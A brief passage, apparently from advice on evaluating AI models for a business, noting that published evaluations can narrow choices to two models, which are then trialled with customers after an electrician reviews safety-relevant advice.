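Few published evaluations will pass the fourth test. Those that fail can still help the firm narrow a long list of models to two. After an electrician has checked the models' advice that could hurt someone, the firm can try both models with randomly chosen customers.
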